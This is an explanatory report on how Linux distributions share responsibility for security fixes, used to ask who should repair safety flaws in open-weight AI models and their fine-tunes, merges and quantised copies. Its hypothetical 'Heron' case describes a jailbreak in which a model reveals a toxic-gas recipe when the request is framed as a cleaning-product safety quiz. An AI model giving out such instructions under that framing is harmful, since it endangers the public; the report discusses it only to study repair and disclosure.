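# Who is responsible for safety fixes in open-weight AI models: lessons from Linux distributions

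## Distributions, open-weight models and two kinds of responsibility

A Linux distribution is a project or company that combines programs written by other people into a working operating system and maintains it for its users. Debian, which Ian Murdock founded in 1993, is one of the oldest and largest. When someone finds a security flaw in one of a distribution's programs, users expect the distribution to send them a repaired version. It usually does, although the people who send it may not have written any of the program.

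An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. People often train these models further on their own data, combine them, compress them and publish the results, which other people then alter again. As with Linux distributions, a long chain of people pass on work that began elsewhere. But nobody has settled what should happen when someone discovers that the original model gives dangerous answers to requests it should have refused, including who must tell the rest of the chain, who must repair the altered copies, and who is responsible for the harm if no repair comes.

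### From author to package to user

Linux users don't have to use a distribution. They could download the kernel (the core of the system) and every application as source code, the text that programmers write, and compile it all themselves. Debian's *Definitions and overview* explains that few people do this because it is slow and easy to get wrong.

A programmer writes a small program for opening compressed files and publishes the source code. A Debian volunteer, the package's maintainer, adds instructions for building and installing it, adjusts it to Debian's standards and uploads the result as a package. According to the Debian Handbook's *The Inner Workings of the Debian Project*, a team called the ftpmasters checks the licence of each new package before it enters the archive, and other teams compile it for each type of processor. The package first enters a development branch called unstable,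 moves to another called testing if no serious bug blocks it, and reaches most users with the next stable release. A tool called apt then downloads it to the user's machine, with any other packages it needs.

Debian 13, the stable release announced in August 2025, contains 69,830 packages and nearly 1.5 billion lines of code (Debian, 2025). Debian's developers wrote very little of that code. They mostly package existing software and pass bug reports back to its authors. At a slightly earlier count, about 1,120 volunteer maintainers shared about 65,000 packages, an average of 58 each. One program often yields several packages, so the average maintainer handles fewer than 58 programs.

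Programmers picture this traffic as a stream, with the maker of the original upstream and anyone who adapts or redistributes it downstream. *Upstream and downstream*, by Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu distribution, uses examples to show that the terms are relative. Ubuntu takes its packages from Debian, and Kubuntu is a variant of Ubuntu. Debian is therefore downstream of a program's author and upstream of both Ubuntu and Kubuntu. Improvements can also travel upstream. Ubuntu's maintainers try to send theirs to Debian, partly because they may have to reconcile any change that exists only in Ubuntu with each new version from Debian.

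A fix is usually a patch, a file that lists lines to remove from the source code and lines to add. A patch for a security flaw can be very short, and anyone who reads the programming language can see what it does.

If the same flaw is in Debian, Ubuntu and forty other products, the people repairing it need a shared way to identify it, which a CVE number provides. CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public catalogue that dates from 1999. The MITRE corporation maintains it with sponsorship from the US government, according to *CVEs and the NVD Process* by NIST, the US standards agency. Each entry has an identifier, a description of the flaw and the software it affects. CVE-2004-2761, for instance, concerns a cryptographic algorithm that faster computers had made unsafe. More than 530 organisations can now issue the numbers, Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported, and Debian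 is one of them. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) require a single number for products that are vulnerable because they share the same code.

A CVE number only identifies a flaw, and the organisation that issues it does not become responsible for the repair by doing so. The number also doesn't indicate how urgent the flaw is, as Ray Carney of the security firm Tenable said at a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July. Debian's security team therefore looks up every new number, works out which package it affects and decides for itself whether the flaw is serious on a Debian system.

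### From base model to derivative

A language model turns the text so far into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and even a modest open model has several billion of them. A program sets the weights during training by repeatedly comparing the model's predictions with real text, over an enormous quantity of writing, and adjusting the weights in the direction that would have improved those predictions. The result is a very large file of numbers, and a reader could not point to any passage in it as the rule about poisons, for example.

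After this process, a model will continue almost any text, including a recipe for nerve gas. Developers therefore train it again to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. In one common method, people score the model's answers, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Safety training is the part of this second stage that teaches refusal. It makes refusal likely but doesn't reliably remove what the model learned before. Because it adjusts the same weights the model uses for everything else, any later change to those weights can disturb it. A safety flaw is harmful behaviour that safety training should have prevented.

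In this report, a base model is the model others start from, including any instruction and safety training its developer gave it. (Engineers often use the term only for a model that has had neither.) A derivative is anything people make from a base model, and there are four common ways to make one.

Fine-tuning means training the base model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a law firm's old contracts. All the weights may move a little. An adapter gets a similar effect from a small add-on file. Suppose one layer's weights form a square table *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 17 million in all. In the widely used design known as low-rank adaptation, the fine-tuner leaves *W* alone and trains two thin tables instead, *B* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then runs on

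*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

and the two thin tables together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as *W*.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models, usually ones derived from the same base model, and may need no training. Sometimes the weights are just averaged number by number. A quantised copy stores each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, so a model with 8 billion weights shrinks from 16 gigabytes to roughly 4 and fits on an ordinary laptop. People also apply these steps one after another, so a derivative may be a quantised copy of a merge of two fine-tunes.

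Derivatives reach users by two routes. A host, such as Hugging Face, stores the files for download. An inference provider runs the model on its own machines and sells access. Some companies do both, but Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* shows that the two roles are quite different. (The document came from a workshop that this non-profit held with the code-hosting company GitHub in April 2024.) A company that runs the model can see how customers use it and can replace it quickly, while one that only distributes the files has little idea what happens to them afterwards.

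The parallel with packages is fairly close. The base developer corresponds to the program's author, the fine-tuner to the package maintainer, and the host to the archive. A derivative of a derivative model corresponds to Kubuntu. But a Debian maintainer normally has the source code and can rebuild the program from it, whereas a fine-tuner often has the weights without the data that produced them. (There are exceptions. Partnership on AI counts two research models, OLMo and Pythia, as more open than Meta's Llama 3, partly because more of their components are public.) Debian also checks a package before admitting it. Partnership on AI raised the idea that hosts might review models before upload, but worried that this could turn a neutral platform into a publisher. The most important difference here is that nobody can edit weights line by line, as a programmer can edit code.

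People also disagree about whether a safety flaw in a model can have a CVE number. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against this on the grounds that a model tricked into giving a forbidden answer is still computing as its weights dictate. In NVIDIA's view, all models are open to this kind of attack, so a number would give users nothing to act on, and the fault lies with the application that let the request through. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also releases open models, allows one possible exception, for a model deliberately poisoned during training. CVE Board minutes record a similar view from the programme's AI working group, that most issues arise in the applications of models, not in the models.

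The CVE Program's rules leave more room than NVIDIA does for giving CVE numbers to flaws in AI models. An organisation that issues the numbers may not base its decision solely on the product being AI, and it should issue a number whether or not a fix exists. The definition of a vulnerability also covers behaviour that lets somebody violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", though it is unclear whether a developer's ban on poison recipes counts as one. Still, NVIDIA's argument looks weakest when a flaw is specific to one base model and its descendants, because a shared identifier would help people find out whether their model has it.

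### The duty to fix and the liability for harm

Responsibility for a flaw can mean a working duty to find and fix it, or a legal liability to pay or otherwise answer for the harm if nobody does. People can take on the working duty without the threat of liability, even though the work is tedious, and Debian is a good example.

Debian has almost no legal responsibility for the system it distributes. Under its *Disclaimer*, the system comes with "ABSOLUTELY NO WARRANTY, to the extent permitted by applicable law", although a supplier cannot always disclaim everything. In most countries the project cannot hold money or property directly, so other organisations hold it on the project's behalf, and each developer acts as an individual. Under the constitution that Debian (2022) ratified, nobody has to do any work for the project, and volunteers may turn down tasks already assigned to them.

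Debian maintainers' duties are nonetheless specific. When someone reports a security problem in a stable package, Debian expects the maintainer to help the security team produce a fixed version. When a bug is not specific to Debian, the maintainer's job is to see that the report reaches the upstream author, and writing the fix is welcome but optional. If the maintainer can't or won't supply a security update in time, the security team makes the packages itself.

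Nobody can force maintainers to fix bugs, but the duty to fix them still holds because it is tied to the package more than to the person. Maintainers who neglect serious bugs for long enough may lose their packages to someone else, and the distribution can omit a package that nobody repairs from its next release.

The penalty is losing a role, which matters to people who chose to take it on. None of this guarantees a fix, but Debian shows that people can divide up repair work and do it without a court to enforce it. Debian is one project with a long-established culture, so its example does not prove that a company selling a fine-tuned model would behave as well.

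Makers of open-weight models have no comparable division of responsibility. Partnership on AI's workshop produced fifteen measures for reducing risk and named the actors who should carry out each. For example, it gave base developers and hosts the main responsibility for incident response and fine-tuners a supporting role. None of the measures covers repairing a released model and getting the repair into its derivatives.

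### A flaw with four thousand descendants

A hypothetical case shows what is missing. A company releases an open-weight model called Heron, and within a year other people have published 4,000 derivatives of it. Heron refuses to explain how to make a certain toxic gas, but a graduate student notices that it will do so when the request is written as a quiz on the safety of cleaning products. The student reports this to the company, which confirms the flaw, retrains the model and releases Heron 1.1.

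If Heron were a program for opening compressed files, much of the rest would be routine. The flaw would get one CVE number, the author would publish a patch, and each distribution would apply it to its own package and send out the update.

Heron 1.1, however, does not change the 4,000 derivatives, which are all based on the old weights. Many of these derivatives probably have an inherited flaw, one that was already in the base model. In some, fine-tuning may have removed it by accident. Others may have an introduced flaw, one that appeared only when someone made the derivative, and may give away the recipe even if the user never mentions a quiz. A three-person firm sells one derivative to schools as a homework helper and cannot easily afford to repeat its fine-tuning on Heron 1.1. A hobbyist who averaged Heron with two other models no longer answers messages, though people still download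 the merge every day. The host has all the files but knows which ones descend from Heron only if the uploader said so.

So far the student has told only the company. Someone would have to warn the three-person firm, someone would have to test its model, and someone would have to decide whether the firm may keep selling it in the meantime. If a pupil gets the recipe and uses it, a court may have to decide whether the firm, the host or Heron's developer should have prevented it.

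## How Debian and the BSDs turn an upstream fix into an update

Debian has already decided who does each of these jobs for an ordinary program. A fix from 2018 shows how this works in practice, including a small mishap.

The program was pcs, which administrators use to manage clusters of servers. A researcher at Red Hat, which has its own Linux distribution, had found two flaws in it, and fixes for both already existed. *Debian Security Team presentation* (Perez, 2018) gives the date of each step that followed at Debian.

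### From report to advisory

The report reached Debian on 26 March through a private mailing list for distributions. But most flaws are already public when the team learns of them, through bug reports, open mailing lists or the CVE catalogue, which a script downloads twice a day. The catalogue gained about 80 entries a day in 2023, according to *Fixing CVEs on Debian* (Melara, 2025).

One member of the security team normally claims an issue and handles it until the advisory is out. According to Debian, new members start as assistants who can write a complete advisory but can't release the packages, so a full member reviews their work and releases them. The team is very small for such a large archive. Perez counted about ten members, about five of them really active, and Melara gave the same total seven years later. The team once had a formal front desk to make sure somebody read every message,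 but by 2018 its members shared that work informally.

The person handling the report then has to find out whether the flaw is in Debian. Volunteers record the answer in a public database called the *security tracker*. Under its instructions, they should read the code and look for the change that caused the problem rather than rely on the CVE description. One entry from 2005 concerned a flaw in Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages. Debian wasn't affected because it had never applied the patch that introduced the flaw. Another flaw affected the website software Drupal only when it ran on version 5 of the PHP language, which the stable release of the time didn't include. Many entries take less work because Debian doesn't package the software. In the pcs case, stable had only one of the two flaws, an information leak.

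If stable has the flaw, the team contacts the maintainer, who knows the package best. The pcs maintainer heard on the day the report arrived and had an updated package ready and tested a day later. If a stable package's maintainer is unable or unwilling to prepare the update, the security team does it. Debian's older releases move to long-term support, where the support team prepares the vast majority of updates because few maintainers want to help, according to Debian LTS's *CVE triage*.

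In unstable, Debian's development branch, a package's maintainer is mainly responsible for its security, but any other Debian developer may upload a fix. If a bug is serious enough to block a release and has been open for more than a week, Debian suggests giving the maintainer two days' notice, or none if the maintainer has been silent for a week and nobody seems to be working on it. It suggests waiting 15 days for minor changes, but security fixes can go in sooner. Whoever uploads a fix is responsible for anything it breaks. Someone who wants to take over a neglected package must announce this and give the maintainer 21 days to object, then at least seven more days after uploading a new version.

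Before a fix goes out, somebody has to test that it stops the attack and doesn't break anything else. If a working attack is available, Debian asks maintainers to check that it succeeds on the old package and fails on the new one. The security team must also approve the package. The pcs maintainer uploaded his package on 30 March, but Debian rejected it because he was not a full Debian developer, so a developer uploaded it for him on 4 April. The delay probably did no harm, because the parties had moved the agreed publication date from 4 April to 9 April.

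Machines called build daemons then compile the package for each type of processor, as Debian's *Managing Packages* describes. Security packages stay in a private queue until a team member accepts them. The team may publish without a late build for a rare processor, but Debian promises never to publish without the builds for ordinary PCs. The team also checks whether programs that depend on the package still work with the new version.

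The fixed pcs package and its advisory came out on 9 April, two weeks after the report. An advisory describes the flaw and how someone could exploit it, and lists the affected and repaired versions. A team member has to sign it cryptographically, or the announcement list will drop it. Debian's guide advises writers to study the patch and explain the problem in their own words, without playing it down or exaggerating it. A CVE number helps, but the team doesn't wait for one. If the fix is incomplete or breaks something, the team makes another and sends a second advisory with the same advisory number and the suffix -2.

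### Why users don't get the newest version

Upstream fixes often come in a new version of the program, and many users expect Debian to pass that version on. Samuel Henrique, a Debian developer, tried to correct this expectation at DebConf25, the project's July 2025 conference. In his example, reported by Brockmeier (2025) in *Understanding Debian's security processes*, Debian stable has version 4 of a program and the previous stable release has version 3. Someone finds a flaw that affects both, and the upstream author fixes it in version 5.

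Version 5 probably also contains a year or more of other changes. If it reads its settings from a different file, for example, an administrator who installs it for the security fix might find that the server won't start. So Debian backports the fix, which means finding the smallest part of version 5 that removes the flaw and adding it to version 4, then doing the same for version 3.

Maintainers must change as little as possible in a security update, because people rely on the exact behaviour of a stable release. They may not include other improvements. They must take particular care with libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. An update must never change how those programs call the library, because altering even one function could stop dozens of them from working.

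A backported package keeps its old version number with a suffix. If Debian 13 has a package at version 1.5-3, its first security update is 1.5-3+deb13u1. Some security scanners therefore read the old number and report a flaw that Debian has already fixed. Henrique advised their users to tell the supplier that the scanner is broken, since a good one would read Debian's own data.

According to Debian, most upstream fixes apply more or less cleanly to the older version, but the further apart the two versions are, the more likely someone will have to rework the fix, widen it to cover more cases or find another approach. The result is a version of the program that the upstream author never released, and Debian has to take responsibility for it. If the fix rewrites a large amount of code, backporting may be impossible. Debian can then move to the new upstream version, but only in extreme cases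 and after the security team has agreed.

Backporting also requires the source code and permission to change it. Debian hosts some packages outside its official distribution that lack one or the other. Its security team doesn't support them, and Debian says nobody can make security fixes for them. A fine-tuner without the base model's training data has part of the same problem.

### When a fix can wait

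Debian fixes some flaws immediately, some later, and some not at all. The most serious flaws get an advisory and an update straight away. Fixes for less serious ones wait for the next point release, a collection of small updates to stable that comes out every two or three months. If a package regularly has minor flaws, the team may hold a fix until it can publish several together, or until a worse flaw requires an advisory anyway.

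The team may also decide not to fix a flaw. It may be less serious than its publicity suggests, or Debian's default settings may already block it. Henrique gave the example of a bug that researchers had found by feeding random data directly to internal functions that nobody outside the program could reach. Sometimes the fix is too risky. Debian records the decision in the tracker, so users can at least find out that no update is coming.

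Debian's job is harder when the upstream author has dealt with a flaw by removing a feature. For example, if a program supports several network protocols, its author might drop one instead of repairing it. Henrique thinks the author is entitled to do that, but Debian can't normally take a feature away from people who installed a stable release partly because they needed it. The team compares the harm from the flaw with the harm from losing the feature. If the flaw is bad enough, the team removes the feature. Otherwise, the change waits for the next release. In a few cases, Debian has removed an entire package because it was too badly broken to keep.

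Brockmeier also reported Henrique's figures for 2024. That year, the CVE programme published 40,274 entries, while Debian fixed 2,046 flaws in stable and issued 255 advisories. There can be fewer advisories than fixes because one advisory can cover several flaws, and many minor repairs go out in point releases without an advisory.

Much of the catalogue concerns software that Debian doesn't ship, so these figures don't mean that Debian ignored 95% of it. The share of flaws in stable that Debian left unrepaired would be a better measure, but the figures don't include it. Henrique also counted 56 flaws relevant to Debian that appeared in a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. That is 0.14% of the catalogue's entries for the year (the article prints 0.01%, which must be a slip). Attackers may have used others without anyone noticing, but a team of about ten people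 could not do this job if it treated every entry as an emergency.

False alarms also take up time. Henrique estimated that roughly 20% of the flaws listed for Debian's container images, which are ready-made systems for running a single application, are in source code that never becomes part of the installed program. Debian's tools couldn't yet identify these cases, although a fix was awaiting review.

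### FreeBSD and OpenBSD

The BSDs are a family of operating systems descended from a version of Unix written at the University of California, Berkeley. FreeBSD and OpenBSD are two of the best known. Each keeps its kernel, standard libraries and everyday tools together as a single base system, and its own developers write most of that system. Debian instead assembles even its most basic parts from separate projects.

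For the code that FreeBSD and OpenBSD write themselves, the author and the distributor are the same project. A FreeBSD developer normally fixes the development version first and then copies the change into the supported releases. FreeBSD's security team publishes an advisory, and users can fetch the fixed files with the freebsd-update tool. OpenBSD publishes a numbered list of fixes for each release, with a source patch for each fix, and offers compiled versions through the syspatch tool. Both projects still carry fixes back to older releases, as Debian does, but they don't have to persuade an outside author to help or guess what that author meant.

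Some code in the base systems comes from elsewhere. FreeBSD includes OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers securely, which OpenBSD's developers write. For OpenSSH fixes, OpenBSD is therefore upstream of both FreeBSD and Debian. In 2014, OpenBSD's developers were so unhappy with OpenSSL, an encryption library they got from upstream, that they made their own version, LibreSSL, which they have maintained ever since.

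BSD users install outside applications, such as web browsers, from ports, which are recipes for building the software, or from packages made with those recipes. The rule for ports is looser than the one for the base system, so FreeBSD usually fixes a flaw in a port by moving it to the new upstream version, without trying to preserve the old behaviour. FreeBSD lists flaws in ports in a separate database that users can check their installed packages against. OpenBSD supplies some security updates for ports but doesn't audit them as thoroughly as its base system.

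A fine-tuner is usually like someone who maintains a port, because someone else did the important part of the work. Debian also distributes software written almost entirely by others, but gives it a level of support that the BSDs mostly reserve for their own code. A distributor can therefore take on this duty for software it didn't write, but doing so takes more people and more organisation.

### Distributions made from Debian

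Debian's fixes don't automatically protect everyone who uses Debian's packages. Ubuntu, for example, has its own security team and publishes its own notices, which cover the packages it officially supports. Someone at Ubuntu has to check whether its version has the flaw, even if Debian has already checked its own.

Debian states that the entries in its tracker apply only to Debian, and that anyone who adds or changes packages has to check those separately. They also have to check every flaw that Debian dismissed because it didn't ship the affected software, since a derived distribution might have added it. At DebConf25, Henrique warned users that distributions made from Debian may have security problems that Debian doesn't.

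Debian publishes what it knows about a flaw, including the repaired source code, and coordinates with other distributions that the flaw affects. It doesn't test their packages or promise that its fixes will work on them. If Heron's developer did the same for the makers of its 4,000 derivatives, they would have more information than they do now, but the three-person firm would still have to do its own testing.

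### How Debian broke OpenSSL

A distributor can also create a flaw. The best-known example is Debian's 2006 change to OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption.

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, so OpenSSL contains a random number generator. It collects unpredictable data in a pool and scrambles the pool to produce random numbers. The function RAND_add puts data into the pool, and RAND_bytes produces the numbers. Both contained the same short instruction to mix in some data. It was optional in RAND_bytes, but it was how RAND_add put data into the pool.

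In April 2006 a Debian user reported that Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, was producing warnings about OpenSSL. According to *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008), Kurt Roeckx of Debian traced the warnings to these two lines. He wrote to an OpenSSL mailing list, admitted that he didn't know what effect removing them would have on the generator, and asked for opinions. Someone with an OpenSSL address replied, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." Roeckx removed them, and the altered package entered unstable on 17 September 2006 and later became part of the stable release.

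From then on, RAND_add put nothing into the pool. OpenSSL's estimate of how much unpredictable data the pool held kept rising, so no error message appeared. Cox (2008), in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, explains that the only thing left that was even slightly unpredictable was the process ID, a number the operating system gives to each running program. Linux systems at the time had 32,768 of these by default. A Debian user creating a key for secure logins could therefore get only 32,767 different keys of any given type and size.

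That is slightly fewer than 2¹⁵, whereas a properly random 128-bit secret has 2¹²⁸ possible values. An attacker could generate all the weak keys in advance and try each one.

Nobody reported the problem for nearly two years, partly because the numbers from any single run of a program still looked random. The fault showed only when people compared keys from different runs or machines, and Cox couldn't think of a plausible test that would have caught it. If the process ID had also been missing, every key of a given kind would have been identical, and someone would probably have noticed much earlier. Luciano Bello, a Debian developer, eventually found the flaw. According to comments under Cox's article, he noticed it because he kept getting duplicates while generating many primes. He may not have been the first to see it. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is a first-person account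 of finding it almost a year before Bello's report and not reporting it.

People disagreed about whose fault this was. Ben Laurie of OpenSSL complained that Roeckx had asked on the wrong mailing list and should have submitted his change as a patch. Edge agreed that he should have submitted a patch, which would probably have received more careful attention, but pointed out that OpenSSL's website described the list Roeckx used as the place to discuss development. The address Laurie preferred didn't appear in OpenSSL's documentation. One of Cox's readers argued that the reply had approved the change only for debugging, not for a version that Debian would send to everyone, and Cox accepted that it could be read that way.

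Cox thought the process had failed. A maintainer who knew he didn't understand the code asked the experts and got bad advice, and nobody then showed them the change itself. Cox seems right, and the failure exposes a limit of Debian's security procedure. The change was tiny, so a rule to keep changes small would not have prevented it. It entered unstable as ordinary maintenance, so it didn't need the security team's approval. Debian now advises developers who repair other people's packages that it is better to leave a serious bug open than to upload a patch that hides it, and that advice would have applied here.

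Debian published the repaired library on 13 May 2008, and users could install it like any other update. But the update only stopped OpenSSL from making more weak keys. In the accompanying advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, Weimer (2008) told users to replace every key that the faulty versions had generated, including keys for secure logins, private networks and websites. Users had copied some of these keys to computers that had never run Debian. Even a properly generated key for the Digital Signature Algorithm was compromised if its owner had used it on an affected machine, because each signature made with such a key needs a fresh secret random number.

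Debian released a program to detect weak keys and, a day later, a separate advisory for OpenSSH. CERT, an organisation that issues security alerts, warned that after the update servers might refuse users who still had weak keys. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, scanned more than 50,000 web servers daily and found 751 with vulnerable certificates, the files that prove a website's identity. The servers' owners replaced these certificates extremely slowly. Attackers were still exploiting the flaw in 2024, according to *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug*.

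Debian had introduced this flaw, and Ubuntu and other distributions made from Debian inherited it. OpenSSL's developers had nothing to fix in their own version. Edge thought the affected distributions should have coordinated their updates, but acknowledged that even listing them all might be difficult. A fine-tuner whose training accidentally weakens a model's refusals is in much the same position as Debian was. The base developer can't fix the problem by releasing a better base model, and may never hear about it.

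Programmers still cite the case. In April 2026, contributors to a security mailing list were discussing the many flaws people now find with AI, and one suggested that anyone who publishes such a flaw should also have the AI write a patch. May (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied with a link to Cox's article and warned that simple patches that look good can hide serious security problems.

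## Hearing of a flaw in time to act

Debian had two weeks to prepare its pcs fix because someone had reported the flaws to a private mailing list before making them public. An agreed period of secrecy like this is called an embargo. Without one, a distribution learns of a flaw at the same time as attackers, and its users are exposed until the fix is ready.

### The private lists

Openwall, a computer security project, runs two private lists for this purpose. The linux-distros list reaches only Linux distributions, while the distros list also reaches makers of similar systems such as the BSDs. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the rules for both.

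People may report a flaw to the distributions only if it is in open source software, is still secret and will soon be public. The report must also give several distributions something useful to do before then. Minor flaws should go straight to oss-security, a public list. Anyone who finds a flaw in the Linux kernel must tell the kernel's security team first and wait for a fix before telling the distributions.

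The reporter proposes a publication date, which can be at most 14 days away. Openwall prefers less than 7 days and considers one day a reasonable minimum. Until that date, members may tell only colleagues who need to know to work on the fix. They may not tell customers or quietly release the fix early, since an attacker could work out the flaw from it.

When the embargo ends, the reporter must describe the flaw on oss-security in enough detail for distributions outside the private lists to fix it. If the reporter shared an exploit (a working attack) that isn't essential to the description, Openwall suggests publishing the exploit within the following 30 days.

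Openwall (2026) counted 139 reports from January to October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.73 days. Disclosure sometimes takes longer than the limits allow. A flaw in GNU sed, a tool for editing text, took almost 32 days to reach oss-security, although it had appeared elsewhere after 11 days.

A distribution that wants to join must meet nine criteria, of which three matter most here. It must have users outside its own organisation. It must have a public record, at least a year long, of fixing security flaws and releasing the fixes within 10 days of the flaws becoming public, because users of a slower distribution would gain little from a week's warning. And it can't be merely a rebuild of another distribution or depend entirely on one upstream, unless it can explain how early notice would help it release fixes sooner. Kubuntu, which gets its updates from Ubuntu, would probably fail that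 test.

Members must also follow public security discussions, do some of the lists' work and find someone established to vouch for them. Openwall discusses each application in public, so anyone can object.

### How Copy Fail reached the distributions

All this depends on somebody writing to the list. In spring 2026, nobody wrote to it about Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a Linux kernel flaw that let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it.

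Theori, a security company promoting an AI tool for finding vulnerabilities, reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March. The developers added a fix to mainline, the kernel's main version, on 1 April. Most distributions run older versions, so they still needed someone to backport the fix and had no particular reason to hurry.

The flaw got a CVE number about a week before it became news. But Emily Shepherd (2026) complained in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* that the CVE description just repeated the developers' technical note about the code change and didn't explain what an attacker could do.

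The kernel's CVE team also gave Copy Fail a severity score on Saturday 25 April. Openwall's founder, who writes as Solar Designer (2026), checked whether a distribution could have taken this as a warning and found that the team had scored 168 flaws that day. Copy Fail got 7.8 out of 10 and the others got between 7.1 and 9.8, so a distribution that started with the highest scores would have dealt with many others first.

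Theori published the flaw and a working exploit on 29 April. Its website claimed that most major distributions were already shipping the fix. The security analyst Will Dormann pointed out in the online discussion *So CopyFail CVE-2026-31431 is a thing* that none of the four distributions in Theori's demonstration had an update. Fedora 42 and later had the fix, in a kernel built on 23 April. But Fedora hadn't published an advisory, and Dormann couldn't tell whether it had fixed the flaw on purpose.

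Debian stable was still vulnerable on the morning of 30 April. A member of Debian's security team said in the same discussion that the kernel developers released version 6.12.85, on which Debian based its fix, at 11:16 UTC, and that Debian sent its advisory at 20:05. He didn't think Debian could have gone much faster. One volunteer, Salvatore Bonaccorso, did most of the work.

The advisory, which Linux Compatible (2026) reprinted, confirms the date and gives the fixed Debian 13 version as 6.12.85-1. It lists Copy Fail among nearly 400 CVE numbers and does not mention that an exploit was already public. The flaw's page in Debian's security tracker, *CVE-2026-31431*, shows that older releases got separate updates. The Debian 12 advisory is dated 1 May, and Hutchings (2026) announced the Debian 11 update on 2 May in *Debian alert DLA-4560-1 (kernel)*.

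Debian therefore released its updates between one and three days after publication, well within the 10 days that Openwall asks of its members. But the fix had been in mainline for four weeks by then, and with a week's warning Debian could probably have had all three updates ready at publication.

### Whose job was it to warn them?

The kernel team denied that it was responsible for announcing the flaw. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, explained in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (2026) that the security team finds the right developer, gets the flaw fixed and gets the fix merged into the mainline kernel, which Linus Torvalds maintains. "Once it lands in Linus's tree, our role is over," he wrote. The team doesn't announce anything to anyone.

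Solar Designer had asked whether the kernel security team could at least alert linux-distros when it knew a flaw was about to attract attention. Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied that the team was not allowed to. He said that if it told anyone early it would have to tell everyone, and that this was the only policy "legal/governmental agencies" had accepted. The team's members also take part as individuals and can't tell even their employers about an unresolved report, according to the LWN summary *Kroah-Hartman: Linux kernel security work*.

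Kroah-Hartman also objects to early-warning lists in general. He thinks they all leak, and he asked why the members of linux-distros deserved a warning more than everyone else who depends on Linux. In his view, customers who pay a distribution for support should ask why it hadn't backported a fix that was already public.

One participant in the discussion suggested a compromise: either the kernel team or the researcher would give the list a week's notice. He argued that even if the news leaked, the result would be no worse than not telling distributions at all. A leak could be worse, because a few attackers could use the flaw while almost everyone else was unaware of it. With Copy Fail, however, every attacker got a working exploit before most distributions had a fix, and a week's notice to the list seems unlikely to have done more damage.

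Sam James of the Gentoo distribution thought the kernel team had known enough to do better. James (2026) quoted Brian Pak, Theori's chief executive, as saying that Theori's original report included a fully working exploit. James also found a message from 27 March on a public kernel list that already mentioned an important part of the problem, but the explanation of the score a month later did not reflect it. He asked whether the CVE team was unaware of postings on public lists. Kroah-Hartman answered only "No", apparently meaning that the team doesn't follow them. Kroah-Hartman had also forgotten what was in Theori's report, which had arrived hundreds or perhaps thousands of reports earlier.

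Pak said Theori hadn't realised that the kernel team wouldn't pass the details on to distributions. In his experience, distributions learned about serious flaws in their own ways, without Theori having to tell them. He and his colleague Andrew Wesie later talked to Wilson (2026) about what went wrong, in the podcast *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways*. Its introduction includes the admission that "mistakes were made".

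Theori could have warned the distributions. Openwall normally treats a flaw as public once the fix is in a public repository, but makes an exception for kernel flaws that the kernel team has just handled. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* also leaves it to the reporter to contact linux-distros after the developers have accepted a fix.

Still, those instructions are discouraging, because they tell reporters in capital letters not to contact the list until there is an accepted fix and they fully understand what doing so will involve. A kernel embargo also starts when a fix is ready and normally lasts up to 7 days, while the distributions' 14 days start with the first message to their list. Qualys, an experienced security company, gave up on dealing with both groups in March 2026. According to a statement that Solar Designer quoted, it would work only with the kernel team in future, although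 it had found the list clearly beneficial because its members tested patches thoroughly and prepared their updates in advance.

Shepherd thought this arrangement left far too much to the outsider who reports a flaw. That person has to find the right developers, notice when the fix is ready, decide whether to tell the distributions, and request a CVE number if one is wanted. She argued that the project is almost always better placed to coordinate this work than "the good Samaritan who did the reporting". But she was also annoyed with Theori for not following the rules.

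The distributions felt let down. The Debian team member said he and his colleagues would have liked a warning, partly so they could help with the backport, but had found out "like everyone else". He accepted, though, that the kernel team had probably never promised to coordinate with them. Under its published disclosure policy, Debian expects experienced researchers to contact the distros list themselves.

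The kernel team, Openwall and Debian all had rules that made the reporter responsible for the warning, but Theori, the reporter, believed the warning would go out through the existing process. Theori deserves most of the blame, because it chose the publication date and could easily have checked whether the distributions in its own demonstration had updates. But the procedure fails whenever a newcomer misunderstands it, so it will fail again. The kernel developers see every report and know which ones came with a working exploit. If their legal position really prevents them from passing on a warning, someone else needs to be responsible for doing so.

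### Are embargoes still worth keeping?

The day before Theori published, Jeremy Stanley asked whether embargoes were still worthwhile. Stanley coordinates security reports for OpenStack, a large collection of programs for running cloud services, and researchers were sending it a large number of flaws they had found with AI. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any such flaw with the same tools. In that case, an embargo would mostly keep the flaw secret from the people who could help.

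Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, also gave practical reasons for making reports public from the start. His team had so many private reports that it was accidentally breaking its own embargoes, sometimes before distributions had had enough warning. Developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services to get help with the fixes. Many more people could work on the reports if they were public.

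His colleagues weren't convinced. They noted that some AI companies promise business customers that models won't learn from their data. Even where models do learn from it, new material took about six months to reach them, while OpenStack's embargoes last at most 90 days. They also argued that searching with AI is slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could find a flaw this way is like saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw. That last argument will soon weaken, because the cost keeps falling. Stanley decided to keep embargoes for the time being but avoid unnecessary ones.

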